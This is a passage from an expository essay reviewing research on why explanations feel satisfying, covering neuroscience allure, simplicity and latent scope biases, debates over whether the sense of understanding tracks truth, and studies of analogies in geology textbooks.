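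Expertise appears to protect people from being swayed by irrelevant brain science. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study, with the plan recorded in advance, of 430 participants ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The brain sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower with the sentence than without it. Unlike the 2008 team, Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that the sentence helps bad explanations more than good ones. They were more struck by how little people distinguished between good explanations, which averaged 0.89, and bad ones, which averaged 0.20. Even some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

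Which finding was explained mattered about as much as how good the explanation was, so an experiment with only one or two findings can easily mislead. Väth and colleagues saw this when 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to +2, the good explanation scored 0.83 without the sentence about the frontal lobe and 0.28 with it. The bad explanation scored −0.04 without the sentence and 0.07 with it.

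The wider claim, that people prefer explanations in terms of smaller parts in any science, has held up less well. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one failed attempt to reproduce the 2016 journal article in which Hopkins and colleagues made the claim. But the attempt also failed to reproduce people's preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was more than five times as large as the effect of smaller parts in the experiment with the lizards. Its failure to find the smaller effect is therefore weak evidence against the claim.

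Three preregistered experiments at Gettysburg College are a more serious problem for the effect. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce it in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, using materials similar, and in some cases identical, to the originals. In *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) found that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be changing over time, but for neuroscience, Bennett and McLaughlin found a decline of only about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which was not statistically significant.

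The best estimate is that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings slightly more satisfying, by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, mainly for people who know little about the brain. There is no good evidence that information about smaller parts has the same effect across the sciences. Cruz and Lombrozo found an effect with jargon from other sciences, but their circular explanations were single sentences with an obvious gap. The bad explanation of the lizards is a whole paragraph about mating, and many readers may not notice that anything is missing.

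## One disease or two: the pull of simple explanations and of unchecked effects

Irrelevant brain science gives readers no reason to believe an explanation, so they are clearly mistaken if it persuades them. Simplicity is harder to judge, because an explanation with one cause is often more likely to be true than one with two. Psychologists have therefore tested whether people favor simple explanations more than the probabilities justify. They have also tested how people react when an explanation predicts effects that nobody has checked for.

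### Sore minttels and purple spots

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the purple spots. The students chose the "most satisfying explanation" from a list of single diseases and pairs. Of those given only this information, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

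That may have been sensible. Suppose each disease affects 1 in 1,000 aliens, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Then 1 in 1,000 aliens has Tritchet's syndrome, but only 1 in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) has both of the others.

The answer changes if the other two diseases are common. Suppose Tritchet's syndrome still affects 1 in 1,000, but Morad's disease and Humel infections each affect 1 in 20. Then 1 in 400 aliens (1/20 × 1/20) has both, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. In a population of 400,000, there would be 400 aliens with Tritchet's syndrome and 1,000 with the pair. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same result:

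P(pair | symptoms) / P(single | symptoms) = P(pair) / P(single) × P(symptoms | pair) / P(symptoms | single) = (1/400) / (1/1,000) × 1/1 = 2.5

The first fraction after the equals sign compares how common the two explanations are before anyone looks at the patient (the prior odds). The second compares how probable the symptoms are under each explanation (the likelihood ratio). It is 1 here because both symptoms are certain under either explanation.

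To see whether people take such probabilities into account, Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that explained both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two varied across eight groups of 18 students. Here are five of the groups:

| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Likelihood of the pair, compared with the single disease | Students who chose the single disease |
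|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1/15 as likely | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 1.1 times as likely | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 1.5 times as likely | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 2 times as likely | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 10 times as likely | 39% |

The students responded to the numbers, but more than a third still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as likely. Although 69% correctly solved a separate problem that required the same calculation, those students were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

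To measure the preference, Lombrozo compared the students with a hypothetical group whose choices exactly match the probabilities. When the pair is twice as likely, a third of that group would choose the single disease. Two-thirds of the students did, so their odds of choosing it were 2:1 instead of 1:2, a factor of four. The estimate from all eight groups was also about four, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. In the example with diseases at 1 in 20, the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. If the same factor applied there, the odds of choosing the single disease would be 1.6 to 1, and about 62% of people would choose the less likely explanation.

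Choosing a simple explanation may also distort what people remember. In a third experiment, 108 students watched aliens test positive or negative on a screen instead of reading the totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that explained both symptoms. When a pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, students who still chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, compared with 8% among students who chose the pair. The estimates did not differ in this way when the single disease was a reasonable choice, so Lombrozo thinks the choice inflated the estimates, rather than high estimates leading to the choice.

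The preference for a single disease became much weaker when students didn't have to multiply the rates. Lombrozo told some of them how many aliens had each pair of diseases, in a case where the pair was about 1.5 times as likely as the single disease. Of these students, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had seen only the separate rates. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one made less difference, and 46% still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity when they aren't given the relevant probability.

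### Counting unexplained causes

Lombrozo's experiments measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation, but people may instead count only the causes that are left unexplained. Suppose Billy is exhausted and losing weight because he has insomnia and has lost his appetite. These two problems could have arisen separately, or depression could have caused both. The explanation with depression has three causes instead of two, but only one of them is unexplained.

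Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call the total number of causes "node simplicity" and the number of unexplained causes "root simplicity". They told 36 people about alien diseases linked in one of two ways. In the first arrangement, as with Billy, one disease could cause two others, which together produced the symptoms. Here 83% preferred the explanation with all three diseases, which left only one cause unexplained. In the second arrangement, one disease could cause another, which produced the symptoms by itself. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and 44% chose the one with more diseases. If people simply wanted fewer causes, they should have preferred the explanation with fewer diseases in both arrangements.

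People might have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together unless something causes both, so in a second experiment Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 people samples of 120 aliens with various combinations of diseases. In the arrangement that resembles Billy's case, people chose as if, before considering the frequencies, they were 69% confident in the explanation with one unexplained cause. Only 8% of participants gave simplicity as a reason for their choice. About half of the people recruited for the two experiments failed questions about the instructions and were excluded, so these results come from careful readers.

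The preference was stronger when the unexplained cause reliably produced its effects. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like such explanations because they are an efficient way to store information for predicting events and deciding what to do. If depression is causing Billy's insomnia and poor appetite, treating it might help with both.

### Black smoke from the engine

A simple explanation can be likely in advance and still account badly for what happened. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or both the wings and the engine did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the landing system is 1,000 times as likely to be the cause. But suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If the crash and the smoke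 together have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 when the landing system fails, but are certain when the wings and engine fail, the odds become:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The explanation with two failures is now ten times as likely as the explanation with one.

Johnson and colleagues think people use a rule of thumb for each part of this calculation, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely in advance and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. To test this, they told people about an elf with two symptoms. One infection could cause both symptoms, while two other diseases could cause one each. The story gave no probabilities, so people could judge only by the number of diseases. One group judged whether they would be more likely to meet, at random, an elf with only the infection or one with both diseases. On a scale from −5 (the single infection) to +5 (the two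 diseases), their average answer was −2.19. Another group judged which of these elves was more likely to develop both symptoms, and their average was +1.41.

In Lombrozo's experiments the diseases always caused their symptoms, so both explanations fit perfectly and complexity had no advantage. Johnson and colleagues made the diseases cause their symptoms less reliably, but adjusted the numbers so that both explanations still fit equally well. The preference for a single disease should therefore not have changed, but it shrank from 3.81 points to 3.00, and then to about 2.5. People still favored the single disease every time.

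In other tasks people prefer complexity. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people choosing curves to fit scattered data points tended to pick ones that were too complicated, and believed that these came closer to the points even when they didn't. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* cites similar findings by Zemla and colleagues from 2017 and reports an experiment with 544 adults on when the preference for simple explanations changes. A single cause was most popular when the alternative was two causes that explained two independent effects, as in Treda's case. It had only a modest advantage over two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and with another causal structure the preference reversed.

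The preference for simple explanations also depends on their subject and purpose. Johnson and colleagues found it was stronger for physical systems than for social ones, where people expect events to have many causes. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, interprets work by Zemla and colleagues as suggesting that a policymaker may want a general explanation while a private investigator wants every detail. So the alien experiments probably overstate how much people prefer simplicity in everyday life, where causes are less reliable and people often want to know more than which disease somebody has.

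### When simplicity is a good guide

If three causes are independent and each has probability *p*, the pair has probability *p*², so the single cause is 1/*p* times as likely as the pair. That makes it 20 times as likely when *p* is 1 in 20, and 1,000 times as likely when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Someone who doesn't know how common the causes are, and has no reason to think the single one is especially rare, will usually do well to choose it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people who are unsure of the probabilities may favor the simpler explanation for this reason, because they assume that diseases are generally rare.

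Simplicity can also help with prediction. Lombrozo points out that a complicated hypothesis can fit accidental features of the data and then do worse on new cases. People who choose an overly complicated curve may feel that they understand the data better because the curve passes closer to the points, but they will predict the next point less accurately.

The first argument depends on the causes being independent and about equally common. If insomnia and loss of appetite tend to occur together, multiplying their rates underestimates how likely the pair is. The argument also doesn't justify the choice of students who knew the rates of all three diseases and still chose a single disease that was ten times less likely. But they made this mistake by relying too heavily on a reasonable rule, and most people in their position stopped using the rule when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the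 pair directly.

### Symptoms nobody has checked

The *latent scope* of an explanation is the set of effects it predicts that nobody has checked for. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, studied it with problems about magic spells. The spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he also has spots or bumps. Homorula has the broader latent scope because it predicts one more unchecked symptom.

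Thirty people typed the explanation they found most satisfying for several such cases. They named the spell with the narrower scope 72% of the time, the broader one 7% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. In another version, Khemlani and colleagues told 26 people that the spells were equally common and always caused their symptoms, then asked which was more likely. The participants had to pick one, and chose the narrower spell 80% of the time.

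In fact both spells are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives:

P(Homorula | lumps) / P(Delimenta | lumps) = P(Homorula) / P(Delimenta) × P(lumps | Homorula) / P(lumps | Delimenta) = 1 × 1 = 1

The prior odds are 1 because the spells are equally common, and the likelihood ratio is 1 because both always cause lumps. Bumps make no difference as long as nobody has looked for them. A victim of Homorula either has lumps with bumps or lumps without bumps, so the probability of lumps is the sum of the two:

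P(lumps | Homorula) = P(lumps and bumps | Homorula) + P(lumps, no bumps | Homorula) = 1 + 0 = 1

If Homorula caused bumps only 30% of the time, the sum would be 0.3 + 0.7, which is still 1. In a group of 100 victims, 50 of each spell, all 100 have lumps, so we can't use lumps to work out which spell a victim suffered. Checking for bumps would settle the question if Homorula always causes them, but before the check we have no reason to favor either spell.

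In *Latent scope bias in categorization*, Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2014) found the same preference when people sorted things into categories. In one of their stories, half the members of an Amazonian tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are spear fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. Most people said he was a hunter.

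### Guessing at the missing net

In 2016, Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil proposed that people guess what missing evidence would show. If an unchecked symptom is rare in the population, people assume that the patient doesn't have it and reject the explanation that predicts it. This is a mistake when we know that the patient has one of two equally common diseases, one of which always causes the symptom. Even if only 5% of the population has the symptom, this patient's chance of having it is 50%. According to Stephan, the three researchers varied how common the unchecked symptom was, and people's preferences changed as the proposal predicts.

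One of Khemlani and colleagues' results fits this account poorly. They asked a separate group how likely Daryl was to have the symptom that only the broader spell causes. The average answer was 0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3, so those people did not assume that the symptom was missing.

Stephan suspected that many people had better reasons for their answers. If you are close enough to see a spear, you should be able to see a net, so being unsure about the net suggests that there isn't one. If you would overlook a net one time in four, you would be unsure about only 12 or 13 of 50 fishermen but all of 50 hunters, so a man you were unsure about would be four times as likely to be a hunter. Stephan also noticed that many of the earlier experiments did not let people answer that both explanations were equally likely.

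When Stephan made people choose, 80% said the man was a hunter, as in the original study. Yet about a third explained in writing that the chances were even. Another 50 people answered on a scale whose middle meant "equally likely", and 74% chose the middle while 24% favored the hunter. Stephan then replaced the spear with a feathered headdress and the net with a golden molar, which is easy to miss. All 50 people who rated this version on the scale chose the middle.

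The word "satisfying" also caused some confusion. In an experiment with 720 people about harmful genetic mutations, 11% favored the mutation with fewer effects when Stephan asked which explanation was the most probable. This rose to 22% when the question was which "is" the most satisfying, and to 28% when "is" was replaced with "would be". Several people explained that it would be better for the patient to have only one problem.

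The last experiment tested the guessing account directly, with photographs of ducks. One mutation turns a duck's beak and feet blue, and another turns only the beak blue. People saw a duck with a blue beak whose feet were under water, so the reason they couldn't see the feet had nothing to do with the feet's color. In the reverse version, the feet were blue, the beak was hidden, and the second mutation turned only the feet blue. Only 6% of people favored the mutation with the single effect. Among those who had also learned that just 5% of ducks had the hidden feature, 12% did. The mistake that Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil describe is therefore real, but only a minority of people make it.

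Stephan's objections don't explain everything in the earlier work. Khemlani and colleagues' first participants could type any answer, including that they couldn't tell, and 72% of their answers still named the narrower spell. The word "satisfying" can't explain all of that if it produces only 22% to 28% in Stephan's experiments. Perhaps many people don't think of "equally likely" as an answer until they see it on a scale. Stephan also notes that children showed a clear preference in experiments that left less room for such reasonable guesses, so the bias may weaken with age.

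### One cause for many behaviors

None of these experiments used analogies, but they suggest how people may respond to an analogy that offers one cause for many behaviors. People will probably find it more likely than a list of separate causes, even when those causes are common enough that the list is more likely to be true. This may make one-cause metaphors for AI, such as "autocomplete", more persuasive. If people count only unexplained causes, even an analogy with many steps can seem simple, as long as the steps all follow from one cause, as the movements of the planets follow from gravity. People who accept such an analogy may also overestimate how often its cause is at work, as Lombrozo's students did with the disease they had chosen.

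Many analogies also make predictions that nobody has checked. Unchecked predictions count neither for nor against an analogy, and Stephan's results suggest that most adults can see this when asked plainly. To test his gas pedal analogy, Bill could time how fast his house warms up at two different thermostat settings.

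## Miasma and germs: is the sense of understanding evidence of truth?

An untested explanation can still feel right, and philosophers disagree about whether that feeling is a reason to believe it. In *Start Making Sense* (2016), J. D. Trout, a philosopher who also works in psychology, compares the theory that foul air makes people ill (miasma theory) with the theory that microbes do (germ theory). He points out that both gave people a sense of understanding, although miasma theory was false. Germ theory displaced miasma theory about 150 years ago, but the older theory still appeals to some people. Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory* (2025) notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became the US health secretary, wrote favorably about it in 2021.

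The theories make different predictions about neighbors who breathe the same air but drink from different wells. Gentry (2024) recounts how the physician John Snow mapped a cholera epidemic in London, traced it to a well polluted by sewage, and persuaded the authorities to close the well over the objections of other doctors. Somebody who believed in miasma had no reason to expect cholera to depend on which well people used. As Cochran notes in *Germs Cause Disease* (2012), germ theory also explains why a disease can spread so fast, since microbes multiply, and why there are so many different diseases, since microbes belong to many species. But miasma theory gave people some right answers too, because avoiding the smell of sewage often means avoiding the germs.

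### Trout's argument

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Scientists and laypeople treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct.
2. An explanation can be good without producing the feeling.
3. An explanation can produce the feeling without being good.
4. In many cases the feeling comes from hindsight and overconfidence.
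5. People who have the feeling tend to accept the explanation and stop looking for others.
6. The feeling is therefore no reason to accept an explanation. What matters is whether the explanation is accurate.

For the second step, Trout points out that someone can know that Bernoulli's principle applies to planes and still not feel that they understand why planes fly. The principle relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. The third step rests on the history of science. The ancient physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile, and the astronomer Ptolemy was certain that the earth was at the center of the universe.

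The evidence for the fourth step comes from psychology. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias, meaning they remembered their estimates as closer to what they believed had happened. Trout thinks scientists are in the same position when they explain a result they already know, because the result then seems to have been predictable.

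In a 1977 study of overconfidence, people chose which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Other researchers have found that physicists and economists are overconfident about their own subjects.

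Ylikoski objects that none of these studies is about explanations, and that other psychologists have disputed whether people are overconfident in general. The experiments with zips and toilets are better evidence, because the participants overrated how well they understood the way things work.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second and third steps. A fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for malaria, but a doctor is right to take it into account. Likewise, the feeling is evidence for an explanation if true explanations produce it more often than false ones do. Suppose that 20 of 100 explanations are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones feel right. Then 18 true explanations and 48 false ones feel right. Most of the explanations that feel right are false, as Trout believes they have been historically. Yet an explanation that feels right has a 27% chance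 of being true (18/66), compared with 6% for one that doesn't (2/34).

Trout denies that the feeling goes along with accuracy even to this extent. But in the study of causes of death, people were right more often when they were more confident, though they were far too confident overall. For explanations, we can't learn from a list of famous mistakes how much more often true ones feel right than false ones.

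### Ease and luck

In *Why Fluent Explanations Feel Truth-y*, Trout (2010) later traced the feeling of understanding to *fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. He argued that a fluent explanation feels good and that people mistake this pleasure for a sign of truth. He suggested making explanations harder to process so that people reason about them more deliberately.

People take in familiar ideas more easily, so this account predicts that ideas will seem better as people get used to them. The philosopher John Norton, who heard Trout speak, gives an example in the University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU worth?* (2010). In the 1910s physicists thought Einstein's general theory of relativity was hideously complicated. By the 1970s the standard textbook called Newton's theory monstrous by comparison. Norton was less happy with Trout's examples of ridiculous old explanations,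 such as Aristotle's belief that the wind affects the sex of offspring. Some of these were reasonable by the standards of their time, and they seem silly now partly because the theories behind them are unfamiliar.

If the feeling of understanding is such a poor guide to truth, we need another explanation for why scientists who relied on it made so much progress. In *Wondrous Truths*, Trout attributes their progress to luck. According to Maxwell (2018), in *Review of Wondrous Truths by J. D. Trout*, Trout argues that Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton happened to believe that matter consists of tiny particles, which was close enough to the truth for later scientists to build on. Maxwell objects that Trout neglects Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo, and that the method they developed mattered as well as luck. Trout's answer still allows the feeling to be some evidence of truth, because once scientists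 have roughly correct theories, explanations that fit those theories will feel right to them, and many of these explanations will be true.

### When the feeling is reliable

The philosopher Stephen Grimm defends the sense of understanding on similar grounds. As summarized by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009), Grimm holds that it is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that its reliability depends mainly on whether a person's background beliefs are accurate. Ptolemy believed that the earth stood still, so explanations in which it moved could not feel right to him. But he was presumably right about thousands of ordinary things, such as why his fire wouldn't light or his horse was limping. Grimm complains that Trout counts the spectacular failures and leaves out these ordinary cases.

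Experiments suggest that people are good at finding causes when they have no false beliefs to mislead them. Children as young as two can work out which objects make an unfamiliar machine light up and play music. In another experiment, adults watched the thoughts of three imaginary aliens change and worked out which alien was reading the others' minds. They did much better when they could change the thoughts themselves and see what happened.

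Grimm adds that people have to use their evidence carefully. For example, most people recover from a cold within a week without any remedy. If 100 people with colds take a new remedy and all recover within a week, it may still feel obvious that the remedy worked.

Trout's own evidence fits this picture. In one of his examples, employers and admissions officers who hold unstructured interviews predict applicants' performance less accurately than simple statistical rules do, and less accurately than they would have without the interviews. They seldom learn better, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. Trout also cites a study in which a strict program of feedback eliminated people's overconfidence, though he doubts that scientists ever get such feedback.

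So both sides can accept that the feeling of understanding is a better guide where people quickly find out they are wrong. They disagree about how often that happens. Grimm is thinking of the limping horse, and Trout of the origin of a disease or the cause of a mass extinction, where a wrong answer may survive for centuries.

Fast feedback isn't always enough, because it also has to differ depending on which explanation is right. Anyone who turns up a thermostat soon feels the room getting warmer, but the warming fits the gas-pedal analogy as well as it fits the truth. Someone who leaves a smelly district during an epidemic may stay healthy and conclude that the air was to blame. As of 2009, Ylikoski knew of no experiments on how to make people's sense of understanding more accurate.

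### Illusions among scientists

Scientists have laboratories, statistics and critical colleagues, but Ylikoski argues that they are in some ways more prone to such illusions than people who overrate their understanding of zips. Nobody can give them the correct explanation to compare with their own. They also depend on the work of specialists whose understanding they can't check. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often appear only vaguely in the discussion at the end. And scientists often choose a theory for what it might explain one day, which is even harder to judge than what it explains now.

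Ylikoski suggests seven causes of the illusion in science:

- Scientists don't find familiar things puzzling, so they never discover how little they understand them.
- They collect facts about how an event came about and assume that these explain it, without saying which question the facts answer.
- They praise an explanation's "power" without saying whether they mean that it is accurate, precise, easy to use or true in many conditions.
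- They leave unclear exactly what a theory is supposed to explain, and how much of the work the background assumptions are doing.
- They reason in a circle, restating the finding in the terms of the theory.
- They confuse how well a hypothesis would explain something with how strong the evidence for it is.
- They work hard to master a theory and then confuse understanding the theory with understanding the world.

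The last of these can happen even when the scientist understands the theory correctly. An economics student may learn to solve every equation in a model and still be unable to say what a real economy will do. A historian can understand miasma theory thoroughly even though the theory is false.

Ylikoski admits that these causes are speculative. He found little research that tests them, and he doesn't claim to know how common or strong they are. He suggests that scientists spell out their explanations so that others can criticize them. They could say what they are contrasting an event with, for instance by asking why one household caught cholera when the one next door did not. They could also set out an explanation as a deductive argument, which exposes hidden assumptions. But this would not stop circular reasoning, because a circular argument is logically valid.

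### The feeling and the skill

In *Discussion note*, Henk de Regt (2004) takes up Trout's challenge to philosophers who appeal to understanding, and argues that understanding does matter for knowledge. He doesn't defend the feeling of understanding, and in a later essay he maintains that it "has no epistemic function", meaning that it doesn't help show whether an explanation is true. On his view, scientists instead need the skills to use a theory, for example to build models of particular cases. Even Trout's accurate explanations are therefore of little use to someone who can't reason with them.

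So de Regt and Trout largely agree about the feeling itself. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places both in a tradition that identifies understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. Trout thinks understanding is objective, while de Regt thinks it depends partly on the context and on what people want a theory for. On either view, an observer can test for it. The philosopher Michael Scriven wrote in 1962 that understanding is no more subjective than knowing, and that examinations test both.

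Peter Lipton also distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, which he considers a form of knowledge. He argues that people can gain this knowledge without an explanation. They may learn what causes what by experimenting, see that something had to happen, see that it could happen, or notice through an analogy that two things follow the same pattern. If Lipton is right, an analogy could give someone actual understanding before they can explain anything.

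Unlike de Regt, Lipton thinks the feeling is useful. According to de Regt and colleagues, he proposes that scientists use it to choose the "loveliest" explanation, and that it may reflect good reasons they can't put into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a diagnosis fits before being able to say why. It is plausible that the feeling reflects good reasons when people have a lot of practice and accurate theories, but an experienced doctor who believed in miasma would have had the same sense that a diagnosis fit.

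### A reward for learning

The feeling of understanding might be worth having even if it is often wrong, if it makes people look for explanations. Gopnik (1998), in *Explanation as Orgasm*, compares it to sexual pleasure, which makes people do things that lead to reproduction. The pleasure of explanation likewise makes people, especially children, investigate what causes what. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes a "hmm" of curiosity that starts the search and an "aha" that rewards finding an answer. On this view, the pleasure of explanation can be useful even when an "aha" is false, just as sexual pleasure can be useful even when sex doesn't lead to a baby, as long as people who enjoy explanations learn more in the long run.

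In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) tested whether people find explanations more satisfying when they learn something from them. In the first study, 184 adults each read the answers to four questions, such as why some stars explode. They were more satisfied with an answer when they thought it had taught them something new, contained something to learn or would be useful. Later studies also tested people on the answers. Satisfaction did not reliably predict their multiple-choice scores, and there was only some evidence that it was related to how much they could recall. The last study found that believing one has learned something partly causes the satisfaction.

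These results suggest that the feeling depends much more on apparent learning than on actual learning. But the multiple-choice questions in the second study asked about details of the text, so they didn't test well whether people could reason about new cases. The studies also can't show whether true explanations are more satisfying than false ones, because most of the explanations came from textbooks and reference books, and nearly all were presumably true. The brain-science experiments come closer to testing this. People did prefer good explanations to bad ones, but many of the bad ones were circular rather than false. A direct test would compare a true explanation with a false one that is just as complete, as miasma theory once seemed to be.

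### Asking more questions or stopping

Gopnik's account is mostly about what people do before they find an explanation, whereas Trout worries about what they do afterwards. He suggests that the feeling of understanding works as a "stopping rule", so people who have it decide that they know enough. Ylikoski thinks such a signal is useful because nobody has time to understand everything completely. But it also means that people can stop investigating a false explanation simply because it feels clear.

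In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can deliberately exploit our sense of understanding. When we really understand something, we can more easily classify new cases, see connections, find explanations and pass them on. Someone who wants us to accept a system of beliefs can design it to make all of this feel easy, so that we stop investigating before we notice its flaws. They have an advantage over honest teachers because they don't have to make the system accurate.

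Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which let believers explain almost any event as the work of the same powerful group, and bureaucracies, which reduce complicated values to numbers. A single score makes it easy to rank students and justify decisions about them, and people may stop asking what the score leaves out. Nguyen shows how a false sense of clarity could arise, but not how often it does or how many people it misleads.

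Liquin and Lombrozo found that people who were more satisfied with an answer were more curious about related questions, and no less curious about the original one. This may not count against the idea that satisfaction ends inquiry, because the researchers collected ratings of curiosity and did not observe whether people went on to investigate. A related question can also take the explanation for granted. For example, one answer explained why dinosaurs swallowed stones, and a follow-up question was how much of the stomach the stones took up. A conspiracy theorist can ask such questions for years, and so could a doctor who wanted to know which smells were the most dangerous. To find out that miasma theory was wrong, the doctor would have had to ask why people who breathed the same air did not all get cholera.

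## Analogies in textbooks and news articles: direct tests of felt and actual understanding

Most of the experiments so far measured how people felt about an explanation, but not what they could do with it. Researchers who study analogies in science writing have often measured both, by comparing people who read a text with an analogy to people who read one without it. They have found all four combinations of felt and actual understanding, and in a few experiments the readers with the analogy did worse.

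### What textbook analogies leave out

One geology textbook explains that continents don't sink into the earth's interior because their light crust "acts like a life preserver". The analogy is good, but the sentence doesn't spell it out. Students have to work out for themselves that the crust corresponds to the life preserver and the denser rock below it to the water, and then infer that a heavier piece of crust might sink.

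Griffin and colleagues cite a survey of seven widely used textbooks and online materials for introductory geoscience, which found 874 analogies. Of these, 81% came without any mapping between the source and the target. Usually, these analogies just likened a geological process to an everyday object.

The analogies themselves are often well chosen. *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom* (LaDue and Rhoades, 2026) classifies 550 analogies from textbooks and lab manuals. More of them concerned how or why something happens than what it looks like. One compares a river speeding up in a narrow channel to water from a hose with a thumb over the end. So textbook authors tend to pick sources with a useful relation in them, but they don't say what the relation is.

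Students also may not know the source of an analogy. In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding* (Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), 76 students rated how familiar they were with the objects and events in 28 textbook analogies. Most gave the highest possible rating to blankets and floating ice cubes, and the lowest to a submarine taking on ballast. A majority gave a rating below the middle of the scale to a ship's deck rising as the crew removes cargo. Textbooks use much the same example to explain how the earth's crust rises.

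### Magma and salad dressing

The same 76 students then read 28 sentences about geology, half with the analogies and half without. On a scale from 1 to 5, the analogies raised the average familiarity of the geological concepts from 2.03 to 2.90. They also raised students' predictions of how much they would understand of a short text about each concept, from 2.62 to 3.24. Students who knew the everyday objects better predicted that they would understand more, but this relationship was clear only when the sentences mentioned the objects. This is some evidence that familiarity with the source carries over to the target. One weakness is that the students had just rated the objects, so the sentences with analogies contained words they had recently seen.

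The 2025 experiments by Griffin and colleagues avoided this problem. In the first, 61 students read 37 short statements, for example that magma is less dense than solid rock and therefore rises, "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". They predicted how well they would understand a text on each concept, and their predictions averaged 3.45 out of 5 with analogies and 2.96 without. None of the 37 concepts got a lower average with its analogy, even though the analogies made the statements about nine words longer and students otherwise gave lower ratings to longer and more complicated statements.

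Neither of these experiments tested what students understood, and both asked them about a text they had not read. Someone who believes that analogies help could reasonably predict that a text with analogies will be easier. This would be overconfidence only if the text turned out not to be easier.

In the second 2025 experiment, it did not. Griffin and colleagues put the same 37 statements back into six textbook passages of about 1,000 words each and gave them to 54 other students. Each passage had one version with about six analogies and one with none. The five questions on each passage required causal reasoning about geology and did not mention salad dressing or any other analogy source.

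The analogies did not change students' average prediction or improve their scores. On two of the six topics, weathering and uplift, students who had read the analogies scored about half a standard deviation lower, although the result for uplift fell just short of statistical significance. On weathering, they overestimated their scores by 1.07 questions, compared with 0.23 for the other students.

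These two results are weak evidence of harm. Even if analogies had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of six topics would show a difference this large. The differences between the topics were also not significant. But the experiment could have missed a real effect. With about 27 students in each group, it had only an even chance of detecting an overall difference of half a standard deviation.

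Two posters from 2026 add to the case against simple analogies. *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience* tested undergraduates in an introductory geoscience lab, who are closer to the intended readers of these books than psychology students. With simple analogies, the students understood less and judged their understanding less accurately. The other poster is the work on geology textbooks by Wiley and colleagues, in which simple analogies inflated students' ratings. Its passages covered the same six topics as the 2025 experiment.

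It is unclear why judgments rose in one experiment and not the other. One possibility is that some students in the later work read analogies on only some of the topics, so they could compare passages with and without them. LaDue and Rhoades tell teachers that simple analogies inflate novices' judgments "even when the analogies make no sense", but the 2025 paper they cite for this did not test nonsensical analogies.

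Griffin and colleagues suggest that the salad dressing analogy may reduce understanding by giving readers an early feeling that they have got the point, so that they read the rest less carefully. That feeling could wear off before they rate the whole passage. The researchers also point out that students often skim a textbook for key sentences, which puts them in much the same position as the readers who rated single statements.

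### Explaining what corresponds to what

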